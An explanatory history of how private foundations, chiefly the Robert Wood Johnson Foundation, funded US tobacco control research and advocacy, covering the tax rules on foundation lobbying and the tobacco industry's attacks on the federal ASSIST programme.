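# Philanthropic funding of tobacco control from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation to Bloomberg

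## Who paid for the campaign against smoking, and why did foundations come late?

Tobacco control is the effort to reduce smoking, and the disease and death it causes, through taxes, laws, public education and help for people who want to quit. In the United States, its funding has come from small donors, large health charities, federal and state budgets and, since the 1990s, a few very large private funders. The main private donor there was the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation (RWJF), a health foundation in Princeton, New Jersey. It put nearly $700 million into tobacco work between 1991 and 2009, according to an evaluation it commissioned, quoted in Open Philanthropy's *BJS Tobacco Report* (2013). From the mid-2000s, Michael Bloomberg, the mayor of New York at the time and founder of a financial data company, played a similar role in low- and middle-income countries.

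The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, the country's largest health foundation, did not make tobacco part of its work until 1991. Medical researchers had published evidence that smoking causes cancer as early as 1939, and in 1964 the Surgeon General, the federal government's leading spokesperson on public health, issued a report linking the two. According to *Tobacco Control*, a case study by the nonprofit consultancy Bridgespan, 42 percent of American adults smoked that year. Between 1958 and 1968, the share who believed that smoking caused cancer rose from 44 to 78 percent.

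### The field before 1991

The American Cancer Society and the American Heart Association began to speak against smoking in the 1950s. The health economist Kenneth Warner recalls in *Tobacco* (2004), an interview with the Berkeley Media Studies Group, that the early work was mostly education and persuasion. State health departments took the same approach after 1964. Caroline Sparks writes in *Advocacy as a Tobacco Control Strategy* that they mostly paid for programmes that helped individual smokers quit. By the late 1980s, staff at the National Cancer Institute, the federal agency for cancer research, knew that most studies had found such programmes did little to lower the share of people who smoke.

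A more political wing of the campaign grew up in the 1970s, when research began to change the argument by showing that smoking harmed bystanders as well as smokers. Nonsmokers' rights groups relied largely on donations from concerned citizens. One of them, Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights in Berkeley, California, coached local leaders in city after city. By 1992, more than 500 towns and cities had passed ordinances to protect nonsmokers, by Bridgespan's count.

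These groups had very little money. Action on Smoking and Health, whose director John Banzhaf had helped get cigarette advertising off television, used lawsuits, lobbying and complaints to federal agencies. Its budget was still only $1.2 million in 1996, most of it from small individual donations (Marchetti, 1996, *Charities Try to Snuff Out Smoking*, *Chronicle of Philanthropy*). Doctors Ought to Care, a group that had ridiculed cigarette brands since 1977, operated on between $45,000 and $150,000 a year.

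The first substantial funding came from government. In 1988 California voters passed Proposition 99, which raised the tobacco tax and set aside 20 percent of the new revenue for tobacco control. In 1991 the National Cancer Institute began the American Stop Smoking Intervention Study (ASSIST), which paid 17 state health departments to work with coalitions of local groups. Its guidelines gave changes in public policy priority over services to smokers. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later ran a similar programme, IMPACT, in the other 33 states, and by the mid-1990s every state had some funding.

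Others were already working on tobacco control when RWJF entered the field, and smoking was already in decline. Manufacturers' sales peaked at 636.5 billion cigarettes in 1981 and had fallen to 510.9 billion by 1991, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Cigarette Report for 2022* (2023). Any claim about what the foundation later achieved has to account for that decline. But campaigners outside government lacked a steady source of large grants. Sparks notes that of the three national programmes that paid for state coalitions in the 1990s, only RWJF's SmokeLess States put groups other than health departments in charge.

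### What the campaigners wanted from lawmakers

Most of the money in this history went, directly or indirectly, towards a few kinds of policy.

An excise tax is a tax on a particular product. For cigarettes, it is usually a fixed sum per pack. It raises the price, so some smokers quit or cut down and fewer teenagers start. Inflation reduces the real value of a fixed tax, so campaigners have to seek another increase every few years.

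A clean indoor air law bans smoking in workplaces, restaurants, bars or other public places. RWJF's evaluators, quoted by Open Philanthropy, found that such bans covered almost nobody in 1990. By 2009 restaurant bans covered 65 percent of the population, workplace bans 57 percent and bar bans 54 percent. The 1990 figure seems inconsistent with the count of 500 local ordinances by 1992, unless most of the early ordinances only restricted smoking, for instance to separate sections.

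A state preemption law forbids towns and counties from passing stricter rules of their own. It suits the tobacco industry, which would rather deal with one weak statewide rule than with hundreds of local ones. For example, California's Proposition 188 in 1994 would have set statewide limits on smoking and repealed existing state and local laws. Five major tobacco companies supported it, the big health charities opposed it, and voters rejected it.

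The Master Settlement Agreement of 1998 ended lawsuits by 46 states against the cigarette companies for the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies agreed to pay those states $206 billion over 25 years and to limit their marketing, for example by no longer handing out branded merchandise. The $246 billion figure in CBS News' *Cig Sales Still Going Up In Smoke* also includes four states that had settled separately.

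### How RWJF's board came round

For its first twenty years RWJF worked mainly on access to medical care, and before 1988 it had made only six grants on substance abuse of any kind. That year it made alcohol and illegal drugs a priority, but not tobacco. It approved $26.4 million for Fighting Back, a set of community projects that was then the largest private commitment against drugs in the country. It began to address tobacco, the addiction that killed the most Americans, about three years later.

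Steven Schroeder, the physician who became president of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation at the start of the 1990s, gave the reasons for the delay in *The Challenge of Substance Abuse* (2000), an annual report that reviewed ten years of the foundation's grants. Staff had started many of the foundation's programmes, but none of them had pushed for this one. Addiction carried a stigma, the tobacco companies were powerful, and smoking was so common that the trustees' own meetings were full of smoke. Tate (2016), in *Anti Smoking movement from 1950*, points out that earlier anti-cigarette campaigners had faced a product that was only just gaining a foothold in American life, whereas their successors had to oppose one that nearly everybody accepted.

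Schroeder, a former CDC epidemiologist, told the trustees in his interview that he wanted the foundation to consider doing more about substance abuse, including tobacco. He brought the proposal to a board retreat in 1991. The trustees asked how tobacco and alcohol companies would react, how a foundation should handle personal choice when the product is legal, and what the controversy might do to RWJF's reputation. Others worried, according to Marchetti, that the foundation had no experience with tobacco. Some were willing to fight illegal drugs but wanted to leave out tobacco and alcohol, which were legal and backed by strong industries.

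Schroeder gave two accounts of what happened next. In 1996 he told Marchetti that he had won the board over by "the power of numbers". More than 400,000 Americans died of smoking-related diseases each year, and 3,000 children took up smoking each day. In the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's annual report four years later, he gave a longer account that was less flattering to himself, writing, "We almost didn't make it." Nobody at the retreat had disputed the public health case. A handful of trustees had pressed hard for tobacco, citing the data and arguing that since tobacco and alcohol did more damage than illegal drugs, there was no health reason to omit them. Even so, the board agreed only to a compromise, under which the work on alcohol and tobacco would begin with young people, for whom both were already illegal.

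The later version is more believable, partly because the trustees worried about taking on a legal industry and interfering with adults' choices, and a death toll could not settle whether a foundation should do either. Starting with children avoided both worries, so Schroeder's statistic about children was probably more useful in persuading the trustees than his other one. In 1996 much of RWJF's tobacco work still aimed to keep young people from starting to smoke. Teenage smoking was rising at the time, with 27.5 percent of teenagers calling themselves smokers in 1991 and nearly 35 percent in 1995.

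Other foundations had the same fears, and most had no leader like Schroeder. Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission who trained anti-smoking activists, told Marchetti that the industry was a formidable, media-savvy foe that made most foundations nervous. Tax law also worried them because it severely limits what foundations may do to influence legislation. When the California Wellness Foundation gave $4 million in 1994 to inform voters about Proposition 188, many people in the nonprofit world watched to see whether it had come too close to those limits.

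RWJF's arrival also gave other foundations a new excuse to stay out. Nancy Kaufman, one of its vice-presidents, said other grantmakers kept asking her why they should get involved when RWJF was already "the big kid on the block". She thought they were quite wrong. Some did join in, and the Annie E. Casey, Everett, Conrad N. Hilton and Kaiser Family foundations were among the partners in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the national advocacy group that RWJF helped to found in 1996.

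### The sums, and the industry's

Figures for charitable giving mix money promised with money paid. RWJF's annual reports count "authorizations", sums that the board approves in one year and the foundation pays in that year or later. The table below marks the difference. Amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

| Who paid | When | Sum | Commitment or spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Wood Johnson Foundation | 1991–2009 | Nearly $700 million | Spending: grants over the whole period |
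| National Cancer Institute (ASSIST) | 1991–1999 | $165 million | Spending of public money |
| California Wellness Foundation | 1994 | $4 million | Spending: one grant |
| American Legacy Foundation | From 2000 | More than $2 billion | Spending of settlement money |
| Michael Bloomberg | 2006 and 2008 | $375 million | Commitment, in two parts |
| Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation | 2008 | $125 million | Commitment over five years |
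| Cigarette manufacturers | 1997 | $5.66 billion | One year's spending on marketing |
| Cigarette manufacturers | 2002 | $12.47 billion | One year's spending on marketing |

RWJF's tobacco total is easy to confuse with the nearly $700 million it spent on alcohol and illegal drugs. *Two Decades of Investment in Substance-Use Prevention and Treatment* (Binkley, Mack and Preskill, 2014) reviewed that work and left out tobacco. The $780 million that RWJF authorised against substance abuse from 1988 to 2000 covers tobacco, alcohol and drugs together. The foundation's tobacco spending started slowly. In October 1996, five years in, Marchetti put it at a little over $80 million.

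SourceWatch's wiki article *American Stop-Smoking Intervention Study* gives a lower total for ASSIST, about $114 million. That figure covers only the six years to 1997, but the programme ran until September 1999, according to *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts*. The shorter period may explain much of the difference.

The American Legacy Foundation, the largest funder on the list, got its money from the tobacco companies, not from a philanthropist. The Master Settlement Agreement created it. When Warner joined its board, the University of Michigan's *Professor on foundation established to reduce U.S. tobacco usage* said the foundation was expected to have more than $1 billion for public education over four years. The figure of more than $2 billion is Bridgespan's count of what Legacy later spent, mostly on an advertising campaign aimed at teenagers.

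Bloomberg promised $125 million in 2006 for work in poorer countries and another $250 million in 2008, when the Gates Foundation joined him. His later commitments took the total past $1 billion.

These sums were small compared with the industry's spending. RWJF's total spending over nineteen years would have paid for a little over six weeks of cigarette marketing in 1997, or three weeks in 2002. Campaigners often made such comparisons, and if anything they understated the industry's spending. In his report for 2000, Schroeder put the industry's marketing at about $5 billion a year, but the Federal Trade Commission counted $9.6 billion for that year.

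By 2002, however, hardly any of the companies' marketing money went to billboards and magazine pages. They spent about $132 million on newspaper and magazine advertisements that year, down from about $254 million in 1997. Price discounts, which are payments to retailers and wholesalers so that the customer pays less for a pack, took $7.9 billion, or 63 percent of all marketing spending. By 2022, the latest year for which the CDC gives a figure, the total had fallen to $8.01 billion, and discounts made up 86 percent of it. RWJF was spending about $37 million a year on average, so the two sides' spending on persuasion was less unequal than the totals imply. But the discounts also worked against excise taxes, which reduce smoking by making cigarettes more expensive.

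## What did the foundation's early research grants buy?

When RWJF's trustees agreed to work on smoking in 1991, most researchers in the field were epidemiologists tracking who smoked and who got cancer. Their work was little help to legislators who already accepted that cigarettes kill and wanted to know whether a tax would do more than a smoking ban, or whether either would affect teenagers' smoking. RWJF wanted its research money to answer such questions and get the answers to lawmakers, according to the foundation histories that Open Philanthropy quotes. Research probably also suited the nervous board, which could fund a study of cigarette taxes without funding a campaign for them.

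### Three programmes

In January 1992 the board approved $5 million over two years for the Tobacco Policy Research and Evaluation Program. RWJF later called it the first significant investment by any foundation in research on tobacco policy. The programme funded 22 projects in two rounds, in 1993 and 1994. Some grantees had studied tobacco for years, while others were economists, lawyers or political scientists who brought methods from their own fields.

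Two years after that first approval, the board extended the work to alcohol and illegal drugs with $11 million for a successor, the Substance Abuse Policy Research Program. Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Wake Forest Professor Directs Substance Abuse Policy Research Program* (2001) described it as a $54 million program. By the time it closed in 2009, it had made 368 awards worth nearly $60 million, according to Alcohol Reports' *Priorities for policy research on treatments for alcohol and drug use disorders* (2010).

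It is hard to say how much of that went to tobacco. Binkley and colleagues counted 363 projects and classed 338 of them as work on alcohol and drugs, leaving 25 others. But a programme summary from about 2009 listed 24 studies on tobacco taxes and prices alone. The programme surely funded more than one other tobacco study, so the 338 probably include projects that covered several substances.

Researchers proposed their own topics, and the grants were small. Many grantees used existing data to compare figures before and after a policy changed, so they could produce results while legislators were still debating. But a simple before-and-after comparison cannot easily separate the effect of a new law from a trend already under way, and smoking had been falling for years. Some researchers criticised the programme for supporting few experiments or strong substitutes for them. RWJF seems to have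 accepted weaker evidence in exchange for quicker results. One former staff member told Binkley and colleagues that the aim was to influence policymakers and "provide fuel for advocates at the state and local levels".

The third programme, Bridging the Gap, began in 1997 and cost $19.2 million. It grew out of Monitoring the Future, an annual University of Michigan survey that has asked American school students about tobacco, alcohol and drugs since 1975. The survey showed whether teenage smoking was rising or falling, but nobody was systematically tracking the laws and school rules that might explain the changes. RWJF paid Michigan to ask students about prevention programmes and about whether anyone enforced the rules on selling to minors, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Grant Supports Study of Youths and Drugs* reported at the launch. It also paid a team at the University of Illinois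 at Chicago to build databases of the policies. Many of the resulting studies compared matched communities, which partly answered the complaint about weak designs. In 2004 the programme began to turn towards childhood obesity.

One of its later studies examined cigarette advertising in shops and the price discounts that had come to dominate the industry's marketing budget. Sandy Slater and colleagues reported in 2007 that teenagers were more likely to try smoking where shops displayed more cigarette advertising. Price promotions were associated with moving from experimenting to smoking regularly.

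In 1999, RWJF also committed $14 million over five years for work alongside seven new federal tobacco research centres, according to NIH's *Federal Institutes and The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation Create Tobacco Use Research* (1999). All these commitments total less than $100 million, including the studies of alcohol and drugs. RWJF spent far more on the coalitions and campaigners who used the findings.

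### The price of a pack

The foundation's best-known research grantee is Frank Chaloupka, an economist at the University of Illinois at Chicago. He received a grant in the first round, in 1993. In *RWJF and Tobacco Policy Research* (2009), he recalled that when the work began, the conventional wisdom was that higher taxes would not affect smoking because it is so addictive.

In 1981 Eugene Lewit, Douglas Coate and Michael Grossman estimated that teenagers responded strongly to cigarette prices. In 1993 participants at a meeting sponsored by the National Cancer Institute agreed on a range for the price response of the population as a whole, but the response of young people was still an open question. A 1991 study by Jeffrey Wasserman and colleagues had found no statistically significant effect of price on teenage smoking. They argued that earlier researchers had mistaken the effect of smoking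 restrictions for an effect of price, since states with high taxes also tended to have strict rules. Chaloupka's first study of the subject, also from 1991, had found people aged 17 to 24 less responsive to price than older people.

Economists express this response as a price elasticity, the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price rises by 1 percent. Participants in the 1993 meeting put it between −0.3 and −0.5 for smokers overall, and −0.4 is the usual middle figure for adults. If a pack costs $8, including $2 in tax, and the state adds another 80 cents in tax, the price rises by 10 percent. At an elasticity of −0.4, adults who used to buy 1,000 packs a week will buy 960, and the state's weekly revenue from them will rise from $2,000 to $2,688. The tax raises more revenue even as smoking falls, which helps explain why it appealed to legislators with no particular interest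 in public health.

Chaloupka and Grossman (1996) measured the figure for teenagers in *Price, Tobacco Control Policies and Youth Smoking*, with funding from RWJF and the CDC. They used data on 110,717 students from the Monitoring the Future surveys of 1992 to 1994, while Wasserman's team had studied 1,891 young people. A special agreement let them see which county each student lived in, so they could match the answers to local cigarette prices and smoking rules. They estimated how price affected the chance that a student smoked at all and the number of cigarettes that smokers had each day. The two effects added up to an average elasticity of −1.313, about three times the adult figure. In the example above, teenagers who used to buy 1,000 packs would buy about 869.

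The estimates behind that average varied widely. Chaloupka and Grossman ran the calculation four ways and got results from −0.846 to −1.702. The smallest estimate came from the version that accounted for other tobacco policies, the subject of Wasserman's objection. California, Massachusetts and Michigan had raised their taxes sharply and set aside some of the revenue for tobacco control. If teenagers there smoked less, either the higher price or the advertising funded by the tax might have been the reason. Leaving out students who lived within 25 miles of a state with cheaper cigarettes made the estimates larger.

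Even the lowest figure is about twice the adult one, but later work did not settle how strongly young people respond to price. *Youth Smoking in the U.S.* (Gruber 2000) found that price did not seem to matter much for younger teenagers, although it did for older ones. *The Effect of Cigarette Prices on Youth Smoking* (Ross and Chaloupka 2001), which RWJF also funded, still called the earlier evidence on young people mixed. By the end of the decade the evidence had shifted, and *The Impact of Tax and Smoke-Free Air Policy Changes* (Chaloupka, Levy and Huang 2011) cited dozens of studies showing that higher prices reduce tobacco use, particularly among young people and those with low incomes. RWJF published that review, and its lead author had been a grantee for most of two decades. Still, the claim that higher prices reduce smoking is secure, much more so than the claim that teenagers respond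 three times as strongly as adults.

In their 1996 study, Chaloupka and Grossman also found that limits on young people's access to tobacco, such as minimum purchase ages and restrictions on vending machines, had little effect on whether young people smoked. They blamed weak enforcement. The finding was awkward for RWJF, whose trustees had preferred to start with children. At least in the short run, it favoured a tax that adult smokers would also have to pay.

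### From the journal to the statehouse

Much academic work on taxes never reaches legislators. Chaloupka considered RWJF unusual because it funded organisations that were ready to use the results as well as the research itself. He briefed the SmokeLess States coalitions, testified to lawmakers and wrote short summaries for people who wouldn't read an economics paper. The Chicago economists also worked with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids to turn their estimates into forecasts of how a given tax increase would affect a state's revenue, cigarette sales and deaths from smoking.

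An example from January 2005 shows how this worked, though it concerned prevention spending rather than taxes. John Tauras, Chaloupka and colleagues had found that fewer teenagers smoked where states spent more on tobacco control. The Campaign asked Tauras and Chaloupka to estimate what would happen if every state spent the minimum the CDC recommended. The Campaign then issued a press release for each state. According to these releases, Maine could keep 19,870 children from smoking and save 6,350 of them from an early death, and Oregon could keep 25,750 from smoking and save 8,240.

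These figures look more precise than they are. The economists had applied a national estimate to each state, so the releases contained no new evidence about individual states. In those for Maine, Oregon, Indiana and Delaware, the number of lives saved is always 32 percent of the number of children who would not start smoking. Nine years earlier, Chaloupka and Grossman had assumed that one in four smokers dies early, which they called relatively conservative. The releases were still a clever way to get a study into local newspapers, and state legislators are more likely to remember a number for their own state than an elasticity.

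RWJF also funded SmokeLess States, one of the programmes whose spending the economists had measured. The foundation was therefore paying for some of the activity, for research into whether it worked and for the group that publicised the finding. That does not make the finding wrong, and it appeared in the *American Journal of Public Health*, but the overlap is a reason to give more weight to researchers outside the network, such as Gruber, where they studied the same question.

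### Was nicotine a drug?

John Slade, a physician at St. Peter's Medical Center in New Jersey, used his grant to collect and read court papers, patents, industry newsletters and articles by tobacco company scientists. He was looking for evidence that cigarettes met the legal definition of a drug.

Under federal law, a product can count as a drug if it is intended to affect the structure or any function of the body. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, addressed each part of this test in turn in *Nicotine in Cigarettes and Smokeless Tobacco Is a Drug* (1996). Intent was harder to show than nicotine's effect on the body, because companies did not advertise cigarettes as a way to take a dose of nicotine. What their scientists and patent lawyers had written was therefore useful evidence.

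In August 1995 the FDA announced that its own investigation supported a finding that nicotine in cigarettes was a drug, and it invited comments. A year later it made the finding final and issued *Regulations Restricting the Sale and Distribution of Cigarettes and Smokeless Tobacco* (1996), a rule meant to protect children and adolescents. The agency cited Slade's extensive commentary in support. James Bornemeier, who wrote a history of the tobacco programme for RWJF, says Slade's analysis helped FDA staff see how closely tobacco products resembled pharmaceuticals.

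The FDA's victory did not last. In March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency power over tobacco products as customarily marketed. Congress granted that power in 2009, but in a separate law that treats tobacco as its own category. Under a later rule (FDA, 2017), a product is not a drug just because it has the ordinary nicotine effects that companies could legally claim before the court's decision. So regulation now does not rest on the legal argument that Slade had helped to build.

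RWJF's evaluators nevertheless linked the document research to the 2009 law through the FDA's investigation and Senate hearings in 1998. The link is plausible because the investigation did a great deal to change how politicians saw the industry. But the law came thirteen years and a Supreme Court defeat after the citation, and many other people were working for it.

### What the evaluators could count

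RWJF hired the Lewin Group, a health policy consultancy, to find out what the first research programme and its successor had achieved. By January 1997 the first programme's grantees had published 39 articles in peer-reviewed journals and given 54 presentations at professional conferences. The FDA had cited six of the studies in the commentary published with its 1996 rules. About a quarter of the early grantees told interviewers they were relatively new to tobacco policy.

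This is a respectable record for a $5 million programme that had made its first grants less than four years earlier, but it is unclear whether RWJF caused it. The rate at which researchers published articles on tobacco policy had more than doubled between the end of 1985 and mid-1996, and RWJF had funded nothing in the field for most of that time. According to the evaluation itself, the increase could not be credited to the programme. Some of the 39 articles would probably have appeared anyway, with other funding.

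The six citations are weaker evidence of influence than they seem, because a regulator that expects a lawsuit has good reason to cite any study that supports its position, including studies that changed nobody's mind. Open Philanthropy's reviewer noted that it is hard to tell how much these six mattered without knowing how many other studies there were. The reviewer also found little testimony from people inside government about whether they had used the research.

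The figure for newcomers is more encouraging, because a field that had concentrated on disease needed people who understood taxes and law. But grantees reported it themselves, and it means that about three-quarters of them were not new. Comparing grantees with applicants RWJF had turned down would have been more informative, because if most of those applicants studied tobacco policy with other money, the grants added little.

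Chaloupka had already published on young people and cigarette prices two years before the first grant. The CDC helped to pay for the 1996 study, which used existing survey data. RWJF probably made its most distinctive contribution to the price research afterwards, by funding the Campaign and the state coalitions that took the estimates to legislators.

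## What may foundation money pay for when the aim is a law, and how did the industry attack the grants?

RWJF could pay an economist to show that a higher cigarette tax would reduce smoking, and it could pay a coalition to publicise the result. But if it paid the coalition to ask legislators for the tax, the foundation itself would owe a tax. The anti-smoking campaign mainly wanted laws, so RWJF and its grantees needed to know exactly what counted as lobbying. The tobacco companies' lawyers needed to know too, because they spent much of the 1990s accusing health groups of lobbying illegally.

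### What counts as lobbying

US tax law distinguishes private foundations, which one or a few donors fund, from public charities, which have many supporters. Gifts to either are usually tax-deductible, but Congress set much tighter limits on foundations' political activity. Under section 4945 of the tax code, a foundation owes tax on any payment it makes to influence legislation. In 1994 the foundation owed 10 percent of the payment and any manager who knowingly agreed to it owed 2.5 percent, according to the United States Code's *Taxes on taxable expenditures* (1994). The rates are now 20 and 5 percent, and a foundation that fails to correct the payment in time owes a further 100 percent, according to PolicyRisk's *§4945 Taxes on Taxable Expenditures*. A $1 million grant for lobbying could therefore cost a foundation another $1.2 million in tax, so in practice the tax works as a ban.

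The ban is narrower than it seems. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects the tax, describes two kinds of lobbying in a chapter of its staff manual, *Taxable Expenditures of Private Foundations* (1999). Direct lobbying means telling a legislator, or an official who helps make the law, what one thinks of specific legislation. Grass-roots lobbying means trying to sway the public about it. Under the Treasury's regulations, a message to the public generally counts as lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation, takes a view on it and encourages people to act, for example by printing a senator's telephone number.

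Much of a tobacco campaigner's work falls outside both definitions. Asking the FDA to restrict cigarette marketing is not lobbying, because an agency's rule is not legislation. Asking an employer to make its offices smoke-free is not lobbying either, and neither is pressing the police to enforce the ban on sales to minors. An advertisement about how smoke harms waiters is also allowed under the definitions if it mentions no bill. Ballot measures are riskier because the voters count as the legislature, so a leaflet that urges them to vote no is direct lobbying.

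Exceptions also allow a foundation to pay for some work on a specific bill. It may fund nonpartisan analysis, study or research. The study may conclude that the bill is a good idea, as long as it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to judge for themselves and does not directly urge them to act on the bill. A foundation may also pay for technical advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing, which covers much expert testimony. RWJF's research grants fell well within these exceptions.

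A foundation may also lobby in self-defence. According to *Lobbying overview for private foundations*, a summary by the law firm Adler & Colvin, this exception covers only legislation that would affect the foundation's existence, powers, duties or tax-exempt status, or its ability to receive deductible gifts. Under this exception, RWJF could have lobbied against a bill stripping foundations of the power to fund advocacy, but not for a cigarette tax.

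### Paying for a group that lobbies

The rules are looser when a foundation gives money to a public charity that does its own lobbying. The simplest option is a general support grant, which the charity can spend on any of its work. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* gives the example of a charity that tells a foundation it spends a small part of its effort trying to change the state's mental health laws. The foundation gives it a general support grant without earmarking any of the money for that work, and owes no tax even if the charity later spends the grant on lobbying.

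Under the current rule in the IRS's *Specific project grants*, a foundation may give a project up to the part of the project's budget that is not for lobbying, provided it does not earmark the grant for lobbying. If a charity plans to spend $500,000 in one year on a campaign for smoke-free restaurants, including $100,000 on lobbying the state legislature, the foundation may give up to $400,000. If the grant runs for several years, the same limit applies each year to the amount the foundation actually pays out that year.

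The ceiling applies to each foundation separately. A second foundation could give the remaining $100,000, also without earmarking it, and together the two grants would pay for the whole project, including the lobbying, without either foundation owing tax. Even the first grant helps the lobbying, because it frees the charity to spend other money on it. The law allows this indirect help, but it prevents a foundation from directing its money to lobbying or giving a project more than its non-lobbying costs.

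Many foundations seem to have been more cautious than this. Alliance for Justice's *The Project Grant Rule* (2023), a guide for foundations, calls the rule their "secret weapon" and explains that, contrary to popular belief, foundations do not have to forbid charities to lobby with project grants. In an undated letter, the IRS answered questions that a public charity had compiled to help correct misconceptions about lobbying. The first was whether a foundation may give general support to a charity that lobbies, and the IRS answered yes, with certain restrictions.

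RWJF required its SmokeLess States coalitions to raise matching funds from other donors. The coalitions could spend this money on lobbying, which RWJF's own grants could not fund. If anyone asked who had paid for the lobbying, RWJF could point to the other donors.

### How much a charity may lobby

Public charities may lobby as long as lobbying is not a "substantial part" of what they do. That phrase is vague, so since 1976 Congress has let most charities choose a fixed spending limit instead, under section 501(h) of the tax code. The limit is 20 percent of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its charitable purposes in a year, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, with a total cap of $1 million.

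A charity that spends $15 million a year may therefore spend up to $900,000 of it on lobbying. The first three bands allow $100,000, $75,000 and $50,000, and 5 percent of the remaining $13.5 million adds $675,000. Section 4911 of the United States Code limits grass-roots lobbying to a quarter of the total, here $225,000. A charity that exceeds its limit owes a 25 percent tax on the excess, as OpenJurist's *26 USC 4911* sets out, and one that does so repeatedly can lose its tax exemption.

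These figures still apply. Congress never linked them to inflation, so the $1 million maximum has lost most of its value since 1976. A charity reaches that maximum at $17 million of spending, and a charity ten times that size has the same limit. Smaller charities can use a larger share of their spending for lobbying, up to a fifth for one that spends $500,000. Private foundations cannot choose the 501(h) limit.

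A charity that wants to lobby more can work with a social welfare organisation, known as a 501(c)(4) group after another section of the tax code. Such a group may lobby for its cause without a spending limit, but donors cannot deduct their gifts to it as charitable contributions. A private foundation may fund one only for charitable work and must monitor how the group spends the money. The tax on foundations does not apply to a rich individual who pays for advocacy with his own money, as Bloomberg later did.

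### Informing the voters of California

The California Wellness Foundation's $4 million grant in 1994 was probably the boldest use of these rules in the campaign against smoking. Proposition 188 was a specific measure on the ballot, so an advertisement asking voters to reject it would have been direct lobbying. The foundation gave the money to the Public Media Center, a nonprofit advertising agency, for a campaign that took no position. The agency explained what the measure would impose and repeal, presented arguments for and against it, and named its supporters and opponents. Marchetti reported that observers considered the material even-handed.

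The campaign can hardly have been neutral in its effect, since learning that cigarette makers were on one side and doctors and health charities on the other must have been enough for most voters to decide. But the foundation only had to present the relevant facts fairly and let people decide, even if those facts helped one side more. Drew Altman, president of the Kaiser Family Foundation, called the campaign the "single most valiant, aggressive thing that's been done in this area", which also shows how little other foundations had risked.

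### Federal contracts had different rules

The industry's main target was ASSIST, the National Cancer Institute's programme in 17 states. The institute paid state health departments under federal contracts, and the departments passed some of the money on to local groups. Section 4945 did not apply because this was not foundation money. The limits came from the rules for government contractors and Congress's annual spending laws, and they changed while the programme was running.

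A coalition could receive several kinds of funding at once. According to a consultant's report for the industry, Doctors Ought to Care in Washington State was an ASSIST contractor and also received almost $200,000 from SmokeLess States. The table compares the main kinds of funding. The dates for ASSIST come from *Tobacco Industry Challenge to ASSIST*, a chapter by White, Bero and colleagues in the National Cancer Institute's history of the programme.

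| Source of money | Could it pay for lobbying? |
|---|---|
| Foundation grant earmarked for lobbying | Only if the foundation paid the tax |
| Foundation grant for a project | Not by earmarking, and the grant could not exceed the project's non-lobbying budget |
| Foundation grant for general support | Yes, within the charity's own limit |
| Public donations to a charity | Yes, within the charity's own limit |
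| Donations to a 501(c)(4) group | Yes, with no spending limit |
| ASSIST contract, until September 1996 | State legislatures and local councils, but not Congress |
| ASSIST contract, October 1996 to September 1998 | Local councils only |
| ASSIST contract, from October 1998 | No |

The industry helped bring about the last of these changes. In December 1994 the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' trade association, recorded that it had got an amendment added to a law on federal purchasing. The amendment barred contractors, for the first time, from using federal money to lobby local councils. The rule took effect in October 1995 but did not cover older contracts. The government had awarded the ASSIST contracts in 1991, so the rule applied to the programme only when the states signed one-year extensions in 1998.

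Even Sara Mahler, an activist on the industry's side who sent documents to Philip Morris as possible evidence of illegal lobbying, admitted that she did not know how to tell lobbying from education.

### Why the companies went after ASSIST

The campaign against ASSIST is unusually well documented because lawsuits in the 1990s forced the tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal papers. *Public Health under Attack* (White and Bero, 2004) used these papers to show that the industry saw the programme as a major threat because it concentrated on policy and built up local organisations. In the later chapter, White and colleagues analysed 166 documents about plans to counter the programme. The health secretary announced ASSIST on a Friday in October 1991. By the following Wednesday the Tobacco Institute had filed a request for the contract papers and asked members of Congress to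 protest.

The industry worried less about advertising than about local organizing. Susan Stuntz, a senior vice-president of the institute, told its executive committee in 1992 that the biggest challenge in California had been a permanent network of campaigners that reached down to the local level. ASSIST could create the same kind of network in 17 more states. A Philip Morris briefing in 1993 explained that anti-smoking groups had previously had to raise money for salaries and overheads before they could campaign. The government now covered those costs, so the groups could spend all their own money campaigning for bans.

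That is a fair description of how a subsidy works, and it applies equally to a foundation's project grant. The companies were right that public money made lobbying easier even when nobody spent any of it on lobbying, but their claim that this was illegal was wrong, or at least had little support in the law.

Some senators also objected on principle. In August 1992 Malcolm Wallop, Orrin Hatch and Mitch McConnell wrote to the health secretary that once the federal government paid for one side of a policy debate, there would no longer be a debate. Parts of their letter closely matched a document that R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel, had faxed that March. The argument still deserves an answer, because smokers and shopkeepers were paying taxes towards a campaign against their own interests. However, a health department cannot do much of its job if it is allowed to study smoking but not to ask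 for a law against it, and the cigarette companies had ample means to reply. The objection is weaker against a foundation, which spends private money, although the tax breaks for its donors are a reason to limit its lobbying.

### Requests for records

Freedom of information laws let citizens obtain government documents, and the tobacco industry filed requests in bulk. All 17 ASSIST states received at least one from Fiscal Planning Services, a Maryland firm that Philip Morris had hired to coordinate the requests. Others came from trade associations and from law firms that did not name their clients. In a 1996 research plan, the Tobacco Institute called requests to the states "our most useful means of gathering information about our opposition" (quoted in Tobacco Tactics' *Freedom of Information Requests*).

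The documents contained plans that campaigners would have preferred to keep private. Thomas Briant, a Minneapolis lawyer who worked for the institute and for tobacco wholesalers, called the Minnesota papers a road map. They showed which towns the coalitions meant to approach, when, and what restrictions they would propose, so retailers could reach those towns first.

Answering the requests also took staff away from their work. Washington State's health department handed over more than 5,000 pages, which took 360 hours of staff time. Massachusetts hired a half-time lawyer to handle the requests. In Colorado, industry groups obtained more than 6,000 pages and then filed a second request that produced about 5,000 more, which nobody collected.

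### Accusations of illegal lobbying

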